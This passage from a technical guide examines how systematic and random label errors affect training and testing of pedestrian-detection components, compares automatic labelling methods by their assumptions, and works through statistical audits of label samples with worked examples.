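The comparison is imperfect because the systematic errors were not always the same size as the random ones. Islam and colleagues report how well the damaged labels overlapped with the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. For distorted boundaries, the overlap was 0.52 in the systematic version and 0.68 in the random one, so some of the extra harm may come from larger errors. The merged labels are better evidence for the common view, because the systematic version was closer to the originals (0.74, against 0.53 for the random version) yet was among the errors that damaged the network most.

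The network's tolerance of systematic errors also may not extend to those of an automatic labeller. Islam and colleagues introduced these errors for a random subset of the images, so similar hearts appeared with correct labels elsewhere in the training set. An automatic labeller that fails at night leaves far fewer correctly labelled night images. The network can also learn to expect its errors when an image is dark.

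A developer also cannot count on a model to tolerate purely random errors. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly changed the labels of genetic sequences from viruses, with probabilities from 0 to 0.95. The predictions of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, began to diverge only at a probability of about 0.75. At much lower probabilities, a neural network behaved erratically and stopped predicting one of the viruses, which the paper calls inexplicable. Memorisation may contribute, since *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* points out that large networks can fit even badly corrupted training labels and then perform poorly on new data. The calculation above also assumes enough data to average the errors out, and a real network may have too few examples of a rare class.

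Penquitt and colleagues scored object detectors on both the original and the corrected labels. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without false alarms. On KITTI, three detectors fine-tuned on the original labels scored much lower on the corrected ones, with RT-DETR-L falling from 78.5 to 27.3. Three general detectors, which find objects from a text description, scored higher on the corrected labels, and the best of them, Grounding DINO, rose from 29.2 to 39.4.

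The fine-tuned detectors may have learned to leave out the objects that KITTI's annotators left out. This is a likelier explanation than the small size of many newly labelled objects, which could explain lower scores for every detector, but not the higher scores that half of them got. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, though, and part of the gap comes from different labelling rules, because the corrected labels include objects in regions that KITTI deliberately ignored. Ignoring those regions is correct behaviour for a component trained to do so. On Cityscapes, where far fewer objects lacked a label, RT-DETR-L's score rose from 38.2 to 42.5.

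On this evidence, the common view is roughly right about which errors are worse, but it does not give a safe percentage for either kind. A developer can find a limit for a particular component by running Schnitzer and colleagues' proposed sensitivity experiment at several error rates instead of one. For instance, the developer could take hand-labelled data of pedestrians at night, remove 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels, mostly where the automatic labeller is known to fail, and train a component on each version. If the component meets its night requirement at 10% but not at 20%, 10% is the highest defensible limit for that network and pattern of errors, and a cautious developer would set it lower.

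### How wrong test labels distort the result

The effect on testing is easier to calculate. A test counts how often the component disagrees with the labels. Let e be the component's true error rate and h the error rate of the test labels. In a two-class task, the two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. When both are wrong they give the same wrong answer, and the test counts it as correct. If the errors are independent, the component alone is wrong with probability e(1 − h) and the label alone with probability h(1 − e), so

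measured disagreement = e(1 − h) + h(1 − e) = e + h − 2eh.

With e = 2% and h = 5%, the measured disagreement is 6.8%, more than three times the component's real error rate. This overestimate can be expensive for the developer, but it is conservative.

Shared errors distort the result in the dangerous direction. Let c be the fraction of items on which the component and the label are both wrong. The general formula is

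measured disagreement = e + h − 2c.

When the errors coincide completely, e, h and c are all equal and the measured disagreement is zero, however bad the component is. The test cannot measure c, because the component's output matches the label wherever their errors coincide. Since c cannot be larger than h, the component's true error rate can be as high as the measured disagreement plus h.

In the running example, the labels omit 1,000 of the 20,000 pedestrians. Suppose the component has learned to miss those same 1,000 and also misses 2% of the other 19,000, which is 380. The test counts only the 19,000 labelled pedestrians, so the measured miss rate is 380/19,000 = 2.0%. The true miss rate is 1,380/20,000 = 6.9%, so the component violates the 5% requirement even though it appears to meet it comfortably.

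A better component misses 2% of all pedestrians, labelled or not. It misses 380 labelled pedestrians and 20 unlabelled ones. Neither component reports a pedestrian where there is none.

| | Component that shares the label errors | Component with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed | 1,380 | 400 |
| True miss rate | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Measured miss rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Correct detections counted as false alarms | 0 | 980 |

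The two components have the same measured miss rate. Their test results differ only in the 980 supposed false alarms, which count against the better component. A developer who chose between them on these results would pick the one that misses more than three times as many pedestrians.

Reporting day and night separately would not expose the problem. If all 1,000 unlabelled pedestrians are at night, the test includes 20 misses among the 1,000 labelled pedestrians at night and 360 among the 18,000 by day, so the measured miss rate is 2.0% for both. The true miss rate at night is 1,020 out of 2,000, or 51%.

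Adding more crops labelled by the same labeller would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) distinguishes the integrity of evidence, which includes its statistical precision, from its validity, and the extra crops would improve only the integrity.

Label errors can also greatly distort real test results. In Penquitt and colleagues' tests on KITTI, RT-DETR-L led Grounding DINO by 49 points on the original labels but trailed it by 12 on the corrected ones. The paper describes rankings as largely stable across its datasets, but a developer choosing between these two detectors on KITTI would have got opposite answers from the two sets of labels.

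Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, likewise report that systematic errors in both the training and the validation labels can make evaluations misleading. They cite a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, in which large models often appeared more accurate than smaller ones because they had learned to reproduce systematic label errors. If that holds for perception components, a developer who moves to a larger network may see the test score improve partly because the network has copied those errors.

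Justo Miro and colleagues measured how changing only the test labels affects a detector's scores. They randomly moved the validation boxes of a public driving dataset by amounts based on their estimate of its annotation errors. An existing detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, and its average position error rose from 0.46 to 0.65 metres. The 4.5-point fall in average precision was larger than the detector's 2.3-point lead over an earlier method.

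This experiment resembles the independent case, in which bad labels make a component look worse. But the real errors in the dataset are systematic, and a detector trained on boxes with the same shift may have learned to reproduce it. The original score of 30.5 could therefore be too high, and the experiment cannot show by how much. Justo Miro and colleagues say that finding out would require correcting whole datasets and retraining the models on them.

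### Limits for test labels

Because a test cannot reveal shared errors, a cautious developer assumes the worst about every pedestrian missing from the test labels. Let q be the fraction of pedestrians that the labels omit and m the measured miss rate on the rest. If the component misses all the omitted pedestrians, its true miss rate is q + (1 − q)m. For this to stay within a required maximum r, the labels must satisfy

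q ≤ (r − m)/(1 − m).

With r = 5% and m = 2%, the limit is about 3.1%, so the test labels may omit at most 612 of the 20,000 pedestrians. The requirement also applies at night, so they may omit at most 61 of the 2,000 night pedestrians. The labeller in the example omits 5% of pedestrians overall, and 50% of night pedestrians if all its omissions are at night, so its labels are unfit for this test.

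The tolerable label error shrinks as the component's measured miss rate approaches the 5% maximum. At a measured miss rate of 4%, the labels can omit at most 1% of pedestrians, and at 5% they can omit none. If the labels omit more than 5%, no test result can show that the component meets the requirement under this worst-case assumption. The developer can only estimate the omission rate, q, from a checked sample, and should use the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range.

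The formula covers only missed pedestrians. A position requirement needs a similar allowance. If the component must be accurate to within 50 centimetres and the test boxes may be off by 20, a measured error of up to 30 centimetres meets the requirement even when the two errors add up.

Limits on label error will usually be stricter for testing than for training. A component trained on labels that omit 10% of pedestrians at random may still work well, and an accurate test can show that it does. But if the test labels omit 10% of pedestrians, the test can't show that the component misses at most 5% of them without further evidence about the omitted pedestrians.

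That evidence can come from using a source of test labels whose omissions are independent of the component's misses. The component then misses omitted pedestrians at about the same rate as labelled ones, so the measured miss rate is close to the true one. The developer no longer needs the worst-case formula, but has to justify the independence for each condition. For example, human reviewers looking at the same dark crops as the component may miss the same people, while a thermal camera is more likely to miss different ones.

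In test labels, independence from the component's errors can matter more than accuracy. Suppose an automatic labeller omits 3% of pedestrians, and the component trained on its labels misses all of those and 2% of the rest. The true miss rate is 4.9%, but a test against the automatic labels would give 2.0%. If human reviewers labelled the test data instead and omitted 5% of pedestrians, their labels would be less complete. But if their omissions were unrelated to the component's errors, the test would give a miss rate of about 4.9%.

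## Choosing a labelling method by the assumptions it makes

Any method that labels data automatically must rely on some assumption about the data. For example, one method assumes that confident predictions are right, and another assumes that similar images show the same thing. When the assumption fails, it tends to fail for a whole kind of item, such as pedestrians at night, which produces the systematic errors that do the most damage in training. A developer who knows the assumption can therefore predict where the labels are likely to be wrong before checking any.

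### Self-training with pseudo-labels

Self-training is one of the oldest forms of semi-supervised learning. *Self-Validated Learning for Particle Separation* (2025) describes the basic loop:

1. Train a model on the items that people have labelled.
2. Run the model on the unlabelled items. For each item, take the most probable class as the predicted label and its probability as the confidence score.
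3. Add the predictions that score above a threshold to the training set as pseudo-labels.
4. Train the model again on the larger set and go back to step 2.

Self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions, works if those predictions are right and the labelled items resemble the unlabelled ones. *ADAPT* (2025), which uses self-training to keep a malware detector up to date, warns that a model's confidence may not match its real chance of being correct. A model that trains on its own wrong prediction becomes more confident in it, an effect known as confirmation bias.

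A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the model sees only one number for each crop, the contrast between its centre and its edges, on a scale from 0 to 10. People have labelled two daytime pedestrians, with contrasts of 8 and 10, and two empty crops, with contrasts of 0 and 2. The average contrast is m₁ = 9 for "pedestrian" and m₀ = 1 for "no pedestrian". For a crop with contrast x between the two averages, the model calculates the probability of a pedestrian as

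p = (x − m₀)/(m₁ − m₀).

It accepts any label with a confidence of at least 75%. The four unlabelled crops show pedestrians at night, with contrasts of 3, 3, 3.4 and 5.4.

In the first round, p is 25% for the two crops at 3, so the model labels both "no pedestrian" with 75% confidence and adds them to its training set. These two wrong labels raise m₀ from 1 to 2. In the second round, the crop at 3.4 also passes the threshold with the wrong label, and m₀ rises to 2.28.

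| Probability of "pedestrian" | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crops with contrast 3 | 25% | 14% | 11% |
| Crop with contrast 3.4 | 30% | 20% | 17% |
| Crop with contrast 5.4 | 55% | 49% | 46% |

Self-training raises the model's confidence in its first two mistakes from 75% to 89%, although it adds no new information about those crops. The model also stops detecting the crop at 5.4, the only one of the four night pedestrians it had found using just the four human labels, and now finds none of them.

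In this toy model, thousands of correctly labelled empty crops would dilute the mistakes. But a neural network can learn to handle dark crops separately from the rest, and then daytime labels do little to correct its mistakes on the dark ones.

A threshold of 80% would have prevented the mistakes, but it would also have left all four crops without a label. According to *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), the well-known method FixMatch uses a fixed threshold, FlexMatch uses one that adapts to each class, and FreeMatch uses one that adjusts itself. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) describes thresholding as effective but its theoretical justification as heuristic. Developers who have a checked sample can use it to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee.

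Strict thresholds also have a less obvious drawback, which is that the labels they accept can be accurate but add little to training. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) tested a threshold of 0.95 on photographs of the sky. The accepted pseudo-labels were much more accurate than the rejected predictions, yet training on them helped little. Most of the accepted images showed easy, distinctive skies, while ambiguous scenes with mixed clouds tended to fall below the threshold. The paper concludes that the main problem was the lack of new information in the accepted images, rather than wrong labels. A system that labels pedestrians could fail in the same way, by producing thousands of accurate daytime labels and hardly any at night.

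Other measures of confidence may help. *When Confidence Fails* (2025), on labelling every pixel of an image, uses both the probability the model gives its top class and how it spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. It reports that the two measures together clearly separate reliable predictions from confident mistakes. This wouldn't help with a choice between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", because there is only one other class.

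The assumption that labelled and unlabelled items are alike often fails because of how people chose what to label. *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap* (2025) points out that much of the research assumes this choice did not depend on the items' content. A team that labelled its daytime recordings first has broken that assumption. Even a random choice leaves some conditions thinly covered. For example, 10,000 random crops include only about 20 pedestrians at night. If the data change, for instance because the cars move to a new country, people have to label a new starting set.

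A developer can watch for confirmation bias by keeping a fixed set of human-labelled items out of training. If the model's confidence rises from round to round but its accuracy on this set does not, the model is probably reinforcing its own mistakes. Another sign is a steady fall in the share of night crops labelled "pedestrian". This reinforcement can continue for years if a company keeps retraining on the output of models it has released.

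### Label propagation over a similarity graph

Label propagation spreads labels from each item to the items most like it. It needs a measure of similarity, usually the distance between the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from two images. The software then takes these steps:

1. Connect each item to its nearest neighbours, say ten of them, and give each connection a weight w that increases with similarity.
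2. Give every labelled pedestrian a score of 1 and every labelled empty crop a score of 0, and keep these scores fixed.
3. Replace the score of each remaining item with the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, fᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ fⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ.
4. Repeat step 3 until the scores settle, then label everything above 0.5 "pedestrian".

For example, suppose two unlabelled crops, A and B, form a chain between a labelled pedestrian and a labelled empty crop, with equal weights. A settles at 2/3 and B at 1/3, so A becomes "pedestrian" and B becomes "no pedestrian".

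The labels are right if neighbours usually belong to the same class, which depends heavily on the similarity measure. A picture of a pedestrian on a dark street may be closer to a picture of the same street empty than to one of a pedestrian by day. If nine of a night pedestrian's ten neighbours are empty dark crops with scores near 0, the tenth can raise the pedestrian's score only to about 0.1, assuming equal weights. This is likely in the example, because the pool has 49 empty crops for every pedestrian.

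Some items may also have no path to any labelled item. Their scores never move from the starting value, so their labels depend on the programmer's default. The software can list these items, and a developer should check the list before using the labels. Another warning sign is that labels change when the number of neighbours goes from ten to fifteen, or when a different random set of items supplies the starting labels.

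Fredriksson reports accuracy above 90% for graph methods of this kind. He cautions that the test datasets may be too easy, which could make developers overconfident about results on harder, real data.

### Clustering, then naming the clusters

In k-means, the best-known clustering procedure, the developer chooses the number of clusters, k, and the software places k centres among the items. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. A person then looks at a few items in each cluster and gives the whole cluster one label.

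Labels from clustering are right if the clusters match the classes the developer wants, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. The software groups items by whatever varies most in the features, which may be the make of scanner in brain scans from two hospitals or the time of day in road images.

Suppose 100,000 of the million crops are dark and end up in one cluster, together with all 2,000 night pedestrians. A reviewer looks at 50 crops from the cluster. Only 2% of its members are pedestrians, so the chance of seeing none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In that case, the reviewer would name the cluster "no pedestrian" and mislabel every pedestrian at night. Seeing one or two pedestrians would reveal that the cluster is mixed, but no single name would be right for it, so the developer would have to split it or have people label its crops.

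Finding more than one class in a sample from a single cluster is the clearest warning sign, provided the sample is large enough to include the rare class. Developers can also compare the clusters with known facts about each item, such as the camera, city and hour. A cluster that matches one of these almost perfectly may have little to do with the intended classes.

### Weak supervision by labelling rules

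In weak supervision, experts write several rules, each of which outputs "pedestrian", "no pedestrian" or nothing. One rule might detect a tall, narrow group of laser points, another movement at walking speed, and a third a match from an existing image detector. The software runs every rule on every item and estimates each rule's accuracy, either from a small labelled set or from how often the rules agree. It then combines their outputs into a probability, giving more accurate rules more weight.

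The usual way of combining them assumes that the rules make their mistakes independently. Take three rules that are each 80% accurate on both classes, and suppose that pedestrians and empty crops are equally common. If all three output "pedestrian", the probability that they are right is

0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5%.

But if all three rules depend on the same laser detection, they are right or wrong together, so their agreement is no more reliable than a single rule, at 80%. Rain on the laser scanner could then produce thousands of wrong labels with a stated confidence of 98.5%.

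The calculation also needs the correct class frequencies. The pool has 49 empty crops for every pedestrian, so when three independent rules all output "pedestrian", the probability that the crop contains one is only 57%.

Too much agreement between rules can be a sign that their errors share a cause. Three independent rules with 80% accuracy should all agree on 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of the items. If a check confirms that each is about 80% accurate but they all agree on 75% of the items, their errors must overlap more than independent errors would. The developer should also count how often all the rules output nothing. If that happens on 5% of daytime crops and 60% of night crops, the developer lacks rules that work for most night crops.

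### Offline teachers

The offboard labellers at companies such as Waymo are an example of an offline teacher, a large model that labels recordings so that a smaller model can learn from them. The teacher refines an object's box using the whole track, including later frames, then copies the box back to the moments when the object was hard to see. It may also use sensors that the trained component will not have, for instance by using laser points to label images for a component that will have only cameras.

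This method relies on the teacher detecting each object well at some point, and on each track following a single object. Suppose a detector finds a certain pedestrian in 70% of the frames. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in ten consecutive frames would be 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. But if the detector misses the person because of dark clothing, which is the same in every frame, the misses are not independent. Later frames then add little chance of detection, and the pedestrian gets no track.

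Tracks can jump from one person to another in a crowd. Pedestrians also change shape as they walk, so combining laser points from different moments works less well for them than for a parked van. Timing errors like those Justo Miro and colleagues found can misplace boxes too.

Many of these errors break physical rules that software can check. A car whose length grows from 4 to 7 metres, a pedestrian who moves at 60 kilometres per hour, or a track that starts in the middle of an empty road suggests a fault. Developers can also run the tracker backwards through the recording and compare the results. These checks are better at finding misplaced boxes than missing ones, because none of them finds a pedestrian who has no track.

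Labels derived from later frames may mark a person whom the component could not have seen at the moment being labelled. Training on such labels could teach the component to guess, but in testing the developer may need them to measure how often it fails to detect hidden people. It is sensible to record whether each object was visible to the component's own sensors, and to decide separately for training and testing whether to use the labels of hidden objects.

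### Vision-language and language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, while a language model handles only text. Both can label data without any training on the task. The developer writes the class definition as an instruction, sends it to the model with each item, and converts the reply into a label. Many developers let the model reply that it can't tell. Abbaspour and colleagues describe labelling platforms that now include general-purpose models for outlining objects, but they still consider expert verification critical for difficult scenes, such as those with bad weather or road users hiding one another.

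The method assumes that the model learned the concept as the developer intends it, from images reasonably similar to the ones being labelled. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information*, from the self-driving company Aurora, provides recent evidence on both points. It tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 3,821 vehicles in Aurora's recordings. For each vehicle, the models received up to ten pictures and had to identify the make, model and generation, then give the factory dimensions.

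The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average error of 26 centimetres in length and 8 centimetres in both width and height. A baseline that was given the true type of vehicle and always predicted the average size for that type had errors of 30 centimetres in length, 12 in width and 9 in height. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the exact make, model and generation in 98% of cases, while the two weakest models did so in 74%.

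When another vehicle blocked the view, models sometimes invented an answer or described the vehicle in front, so Aurora added an instruction to judge first whether the target vehicle was visible enough to identify. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to work out a vehicle's type before its size raised the average height error from 7 to 10 centimetres. A developer should therefore check the output again after changing an instruction, as they would for a new labeller.

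On 1,931 vehicles from Waymo's public data, the average width error was 25 centimetres, about three times as large as on Aurora's data. In many cases the error came from how width was measured rather than from the model, because Waymo's labels seem to include wing mirrors and factory widths do not. Some human labels were also less accurate than the model's estimates. The box for one partly hidden SUV was 62 centimetres too short because the annotators had laser points only for its rear half.

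Gemini 2.5 Pro's own flags pointed to some of the errors. It flagged 17% of the vehicles as modified or damaged, and its average height error was 14 centimetres on these, against 6 on the rest. Disagreement between models can also help identify errors. For one Hyundai about 90 metres away, the models named four different cars, all wrong. But models can also agree and be wrong. Every model identified a partly hidden Toyota minivan as a Toyota SUV.

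These results are encouraging for vehicles, whose published dimensions a model can recall. The study gives little reason to expect accurate boxes around pedestrians, who have no published dimensions.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating a question can produce different replies. Developers often take the most common one. *Label-free steering* (2026) proves that the chance of a wrong result falls exponentially with the number of replies, provided the right answer is the model's most likely one. If it isn't, taking the most common reply makes a wrong result more likely. With two possible answers and 11 independent replies, a model that is right 60% of the time on an item gets a correct majority 75% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the figure falls to 25%, so even a large majority may be wrong.

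Confidence scores don't reliably show whether labels are correct either. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) describes language models' confidence in their own output as unstable and often too high, and trains a separate model to judge the answers instead.

### What "safe" semi-supervised learning guarantees

Unlabelled data can make a model worse, so researchers have looked for "safe" methods that rule this out. *Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning* (2023) defines a method as safe if a model using extra unlabelled data will be no worse than one trained on the labelled data alone. Some definitions are stricter than others. *Don't fear the unlabelled* requires only that a method's theoretical guarantees be at least as strong as those of the purely supervised model. *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) reserves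 the term "truly safe" for methods that do no worse whatever the true labels of the unlabelled items are.

An influential early method came from Li and Zhou (2011), in *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt*. It builds on the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes while staying as far as possible from the nearest examples. Semi-supervised versions prefer a boundary that runs through regions with few items. When labels are scarce, several such boundaries may fit equally well, and choosing the wrong one can be costly. Li and Zhou's method, S4VM, keeps several candidates. It treats each candidate in turn as the truth and compares a proposed labelling of the unlabelled items with the ordinary SVM's labels. It then chooses the labelling with the best worst-case value of

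earn − λ × lose,

where "earn" is the accuracy gained over the SVM, "lose" is the accuracy given up, and λ sets how heavily a loss counts.

S4VM is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the SVM on the unlabelled items if the true labelling is among the candidates and λ is at least 1. Keeping the SVM's own labels always scores zero, so the chosen labelling must score at least zero under every candidate. If one of the candidates is the true labelling, the real gain is therefore at least as large as the real loss.

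Li and Zhou tested S4VM on 23 datasets of 232 to 1,500 items, with 10 or 100 labelled examples. An earlier semi-supervised SVM did significantly worse than the ordinary SVM in 12 comparisons with 10 labels and 17 with 100 labels, while S4VM never did. But they report that the true labelling was seldom among the candidates, so the theorem cannot account for most of this success. They suggest that combining several boundaries itself improves results.

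"Never significantly worse" also allows small losses. On a dataset of voting records, one version of S4VM averaged 85.4% with 10 labels, against 87.0% for the SVM. S4VM's caution can make it miss large gains too. On one benchmark, the earlier method raised accuracy from 54.5% to 78.3%, while S4VM reached only 54.6%.

The problem is harder when a neural network is trained on unlabelled data that include classes missing from the labelled set. Early in 2020, for example, a system that sorted chest X-rays into known kinds of pneumonia would have had to put COVID-19 cases into one of them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this situation in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, using handwritten digits and small photographs. In the digit test, the labelled set had 60 images of six digits, and the 30,000 unlabelled images also included the other four. Once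 40% of the unlabelled images came from unseen classes, many existing methods did worse than training on the 60 labelled images alone.

Guo and colleagues' method, DS3L, learns a weight for each unlabelled item. It trains the network with the current weights, measures the error on the labelled items, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats. Training takes about three times as long. In their tests, DS3L still beat the ordinary network when more than 60% of the unlabelled images came from unseen classes.

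The theorem behind DS3L is weaker than these results, because it shows only that DS3L's error on the labelled training set is no higher than the ordinary model's. The paper defines the ordinary model as the one with the lowest possible error on that set, so DS3L can at best match it. Two networks can both fit 60 training images perfectly and still differ greatly on new ones. A second theorem covers new data, but it compares DS3L's weights with the best possible weights, not with the ordinary model. The evidence that DS3L is safe even in this limited sense is therefore mostly experimental.

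*Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025) reports that research on semi-supervised learning in real applications still fails to prevent cases where unlabelled data bring no benefit or cause serious harm. *Safe-Student for Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning With Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (He, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that a small labelled set limits how well unfamiliar items can be detected and removed. Firmer guarantees exist for simpler problems. *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints* (2015) shows that safe improvements are possible for one simple classifier without extra assumptions about the data. *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) proves that, with enough data, one of its methods estimates a statistical quantity at least as precisely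 as labelled data alone would.

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would not make a component safe in the engineering sense. If the ordinary model and the semi-supervised one both miss 8% of pedestrians, the guarantee holds, but both models violate a requirement to miss no more than 5%. The guarantee also usually concerns average accuracy. Suppose a semi-supervised model corrects 600 empty crops that the ordinary model labelled "pedestrian", but misses 500 night pedestrians that the ordinary model found. It has 100 more correct labels, so it counts as safe when λ is 1. With λ set to 3, as in some of Li and Zhou's tests, it would need 1,500 corrected crops to offset the 500 missed pedestrians. Under a limit on misses at night, no number of corrected crops could offset them.

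A developer also can't verify S4VM's main assumption, that the true labelling is among the candidates, without the true labels. Safe semi-supervised learning is still a reasonable precaution when choosing between algorithms, but a safety case has to support the claim that the labels are good enough with measured errors in each condition.

### Matching the method to the conditions

For each condition that has its own limits in the label requirement, the developer can ask whether a method's assumption is likely to hold. For pedestrians at night, self-training from about 20 labelled examples is a poor choice, as are graphs or clusters built on features that mostly reflect brightness. An offline teacher with a laser scanner looks more promising because the scanner supplies its own light, although it will still record few points from distant pedestrians. The developer could also run a second labeller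 that relies on a different assumption and send people the items on which the two disagree.

| Method | Its labels are right if | Typical failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | Confident predictions are correct, and labelled items resemble the pool | Early mistakes reinforce themselves; hard items get no label | Confidence rises but accuracy on a fixed human-labelled set does not |
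| Label propagation | Neighbours in the graph share a class | Rare items take the label of a similar-looking background | Labels flip when the number of neighbours changes; groups have no labelled member |
| Clustering and naming | Clusters coincide with the intended classes | A rare class disappears inside a large cluster | Samples are mixed; clusters match camera, city or hour |
| Labelling rules | Rules make independent mistakes and cover every condition | One sensor fault misleads several rules | Rules agree more often than their accuracies allow; no rule applies to many items |
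| Offline teacher | It sees each object well at some point and tracks it correctly | Objects that are never clear get no label; tracks switch objects | Sizes or speeds are impossible; forward and backward tracks differ |
| Vision-language or language model | It learned the concept as the developer defines it, from similar data | It invents answers for hidden objects or applies another definition | Answers change with the wording or the model; many replies decline to answer |

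## Checking a sample of labels by hand

A developer may know where a labelling method is likely to fail without knowing how many labels are wrong. The most direct way to find out is to have people relabel a random sample of the pool and compare their labels with the automatic ones. The existing guidance accepts such checks but sets no error limit, so the developer has to work out how many labels to check.

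### The procedure

1. Define the error to count and set a limit for it. In the running example, the error is a pedestrian crop marked "no pedestrian", and the limit might be 1% of all pedestrians.
2. Draw crops at random from the whole pool, so that each has the same chance of selection.
3. Have at least two experts label every drawn crop without seeing the automatic label or each other's answers.
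4. Settle their disagreements under a written rule, still without the automatic label.
5. Count the errors and calculate the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. Accept the labels only if this upper bound is within the limit.

The measured accuracy of labels can depend heavily on what counts as an error. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked labels that software had extracted from written chest X-ray reports, judging 50 images for each label under two rules. The permissive rule accepted any label that the image could plausibly support, and the stricter rule was closer to clinical practice. Of the labels for an enlarged heart, 70% were right under the permissive rule and 52% under the stricter one. The developer should therefore define an error before anyone sees a result.

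The sample should consist of individual crops, not whole images or recordings. Penquitt and colleagues sampled whole images to estimate the share of objects missing from KITTI. Their margin of error, ±1.3 percentage points, comes from a formula that treats the objects as independent. Objects in the same image share lighting and crowding, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Software can also pick out suspicious crops for checking, but the error rate among those is a poor guide to the rate in the pool.

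### From a count of errors to an upper bound

Suppose the experts check n crops and find k errors. The exact binomial bound is the error rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding k errors or fewer:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i crops out of n. At any higher error rate, so few errors would be even less likely. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most p.

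If the experts find no errors, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, no errors in 300 labels gives an upper bound of about 1%.

In the running example, 1% of the 20,000 pedestrians is 200 crops, which is 0.02% of the pool. Setting 3/n equal to 0.0002 gives n = 15,000, so the experts must check about 15,000 random crops and find no missed pedestrian. Only about 300 of these crops will show a pedestrian. At five seconds a crop, each expert would need about 21 hours.

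The labeller in the example misses 1,000 pedestrians, so the experts would find about 15 of them in this sample. With k = 15, the upper bound is 0.154% of the pool, or 1,540 missed pedestrians. This is 7.7% of the total, so the labels fail the audit. Correcting the 15 wrong labels would still leave 985 in the pool, so the developer has to improve the labeller, run it again and draw a new sample.

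An audit that allows no errors also rejects many good labellers. Suppose a labeller misses 0.5% of pedestrians, half the limit. A sample of 15,000 crops will contain 1.5 of its misses on average, and the chance of drawing none is only 22%. The developer can plan to tolerate a few misses, but this requires a larger sample.

| Missed pedestrians allowed in the sample | Crops to check | Chance that a labeller missing 0.5% of pedestrians passes |
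|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% |
| 5 | 52,600 | 57% |

The developer has to choose a row before the audit starts. Allowing the developer to check 15,000 crops and, after finding one miss, another 8,700 to try to pass under the second row would raise the chance of accepting a labeller that misses exactly 1% of pedestrians from 5% to 7.6%. Each further extension would raise it again.

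A real developer also doesn't know that the pool contains 20,000 pedestrians. The labeller has found 19,000. If all of those labels are right, it can have missed at most 191 crops for the misses to stay within 1% of all pedestrians, so the sample has to grow to about 15,700. If some of the "pedestrian" labels are wrong, the labeller has found fewer pedestrians and the limit is even lower.

### Dividing the pool into strata

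A stratum is a part of the pool that the developer samples separately. Strata are useful partly because a random sample includes few examples of rare conditions. Suppose, as in the clustering example, that 100,000 of the crops are dark and contain the 2,000 night pedestrians. A random sample of 15,000 includes about 1,500 dark crops. If the experts find no misses among them, the upper bound on misses is 3/1,500, or 0.2% of the dark crops. That is 200 crops, so the labeller could still have missed 10% of the pedestrians at night. The experts would need to check about 14,000 dark crops to show that it missed at most 1%.

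Dividing the crops into strata can also reduce the number to check, if the developer can say which strata must contain the misses. Misses can only be among the 981,000 crops marked "no pedestrian", but leaving out the other 19,000 reduces the sample only to about 14,700. A better sensor helps far more. Suppose the recording vehicles carried thermal cameras, and only 40,000 of the 981,000 crops contain anything warm. If every missed pedestrian is among these, then 200 misses would be 0.5% of the stratum, and checking 600 crops without finding a miss would be enough.

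The saving comes entirely from not checking the 941,000 cold crops. When the experts find no misses, the bound on the total depends on the part of the pool they sampled most thinly. To limit the total to 200 misses, each crop needs at least a 1.5% chance of selection, which means checking 600 warm crops and 14,100 cold ones, the same 14,700 as before. A developer who checks only the 600 needs separate evidence that the thermal camera does not miss people, for example on a hot day when the road is as warm as they are.

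Unequal sampling is more useful for estimating an error rate than for showing that it is close to zero. Suppose 900 of the labeller's 1,000 misses are in warm crops and 100 in cold ones, and the experts check 7,500 of each. To estimate the total, they count each miss in the warm sample as about 5 misses and each miss in the cold sample as about 125. The estimate is typically off by about 130 misses, compared with 260 for a simple random sample of the same size.

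However, there is a 45% chance that the cold sample contains no misses. The estimate is then about 900, and the usual formula gives a typical error of only about 60, because a count of zero adds nothing to the calculated error. By the rule of three, the cold crops could still contain up to 376 misses. Calculating an upper bound for each stratum is safer than relying on the weighted average alone.

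### How far to trust the experts

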